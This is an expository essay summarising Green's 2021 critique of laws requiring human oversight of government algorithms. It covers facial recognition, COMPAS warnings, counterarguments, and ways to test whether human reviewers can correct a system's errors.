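Many laws rely on an official or employee who watches over the system and can overrule it. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green first argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, usually making outcomes worse.

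According to Green, a right to ask for human review is also weak because it relies on people who have already been harmed to make the request, and many of them have neither the means nor the knowledge to do so. Such a right adds a reviewer at the last step of the chain but does nothing for the first three.

The second criticism is that human oversight makes bad systems look safe and shifts the blame for them. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, though he had chosen to use a system that he admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

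Green also discusses what amounts to a warning label for experts. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court required a list of concerns about the program to accompany the scores. Green objects that this gives judges contradictory guidance, since the court praised such programs as reliable and also warned that they may be full of errors. Like other general warnings, the list doesn't show which scores are wrong.

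Defenders of human oversight can point to some evidence in its favor. Green cites one study in which staff at a Pennsylvania child welfare agency overruled many of an algorithm's errors. In the experiments on AI advice, people were usually a little better than chance at telling right advice from wrong, and some designs helped them. Green accepts that oversight can be improved, for instance by asking overseers to make their own decision before they see the software's, but doubts that training or design can solve the problem. Training reduces but doesn't eliminate people's tendency to defer to machines, and judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

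A stronger reply is that some reviews don't involve judging a prediction. A clerk who compares the bank's record of a debt with the applicant's receipt doesn't have to be better than the software at predicting who will repay. Green's criticism also concerns people who judge individual decisions as the software makes them, so it doesn't apply to an auditor who looks for patterns across thousands of past decisions. The auditor's findings could then be used to train overseers. For example, an employee who has learned that the software underestimates new businesses' income knows to reopen cases involving those businesses.

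None of these replies helps if the system should not exist. Green points out that even perfect overseers would not make it acceptable to use an accurate system for an unjust purpose. Green would therefore require public agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and obtain public approval before they start. A bank could run a similar experiment before promising applicants a human review. It could give its reviewers a set of past refusals, including some it had already confirmed were mistakes, and count how many correct and how many mistaken refusals they reversed.
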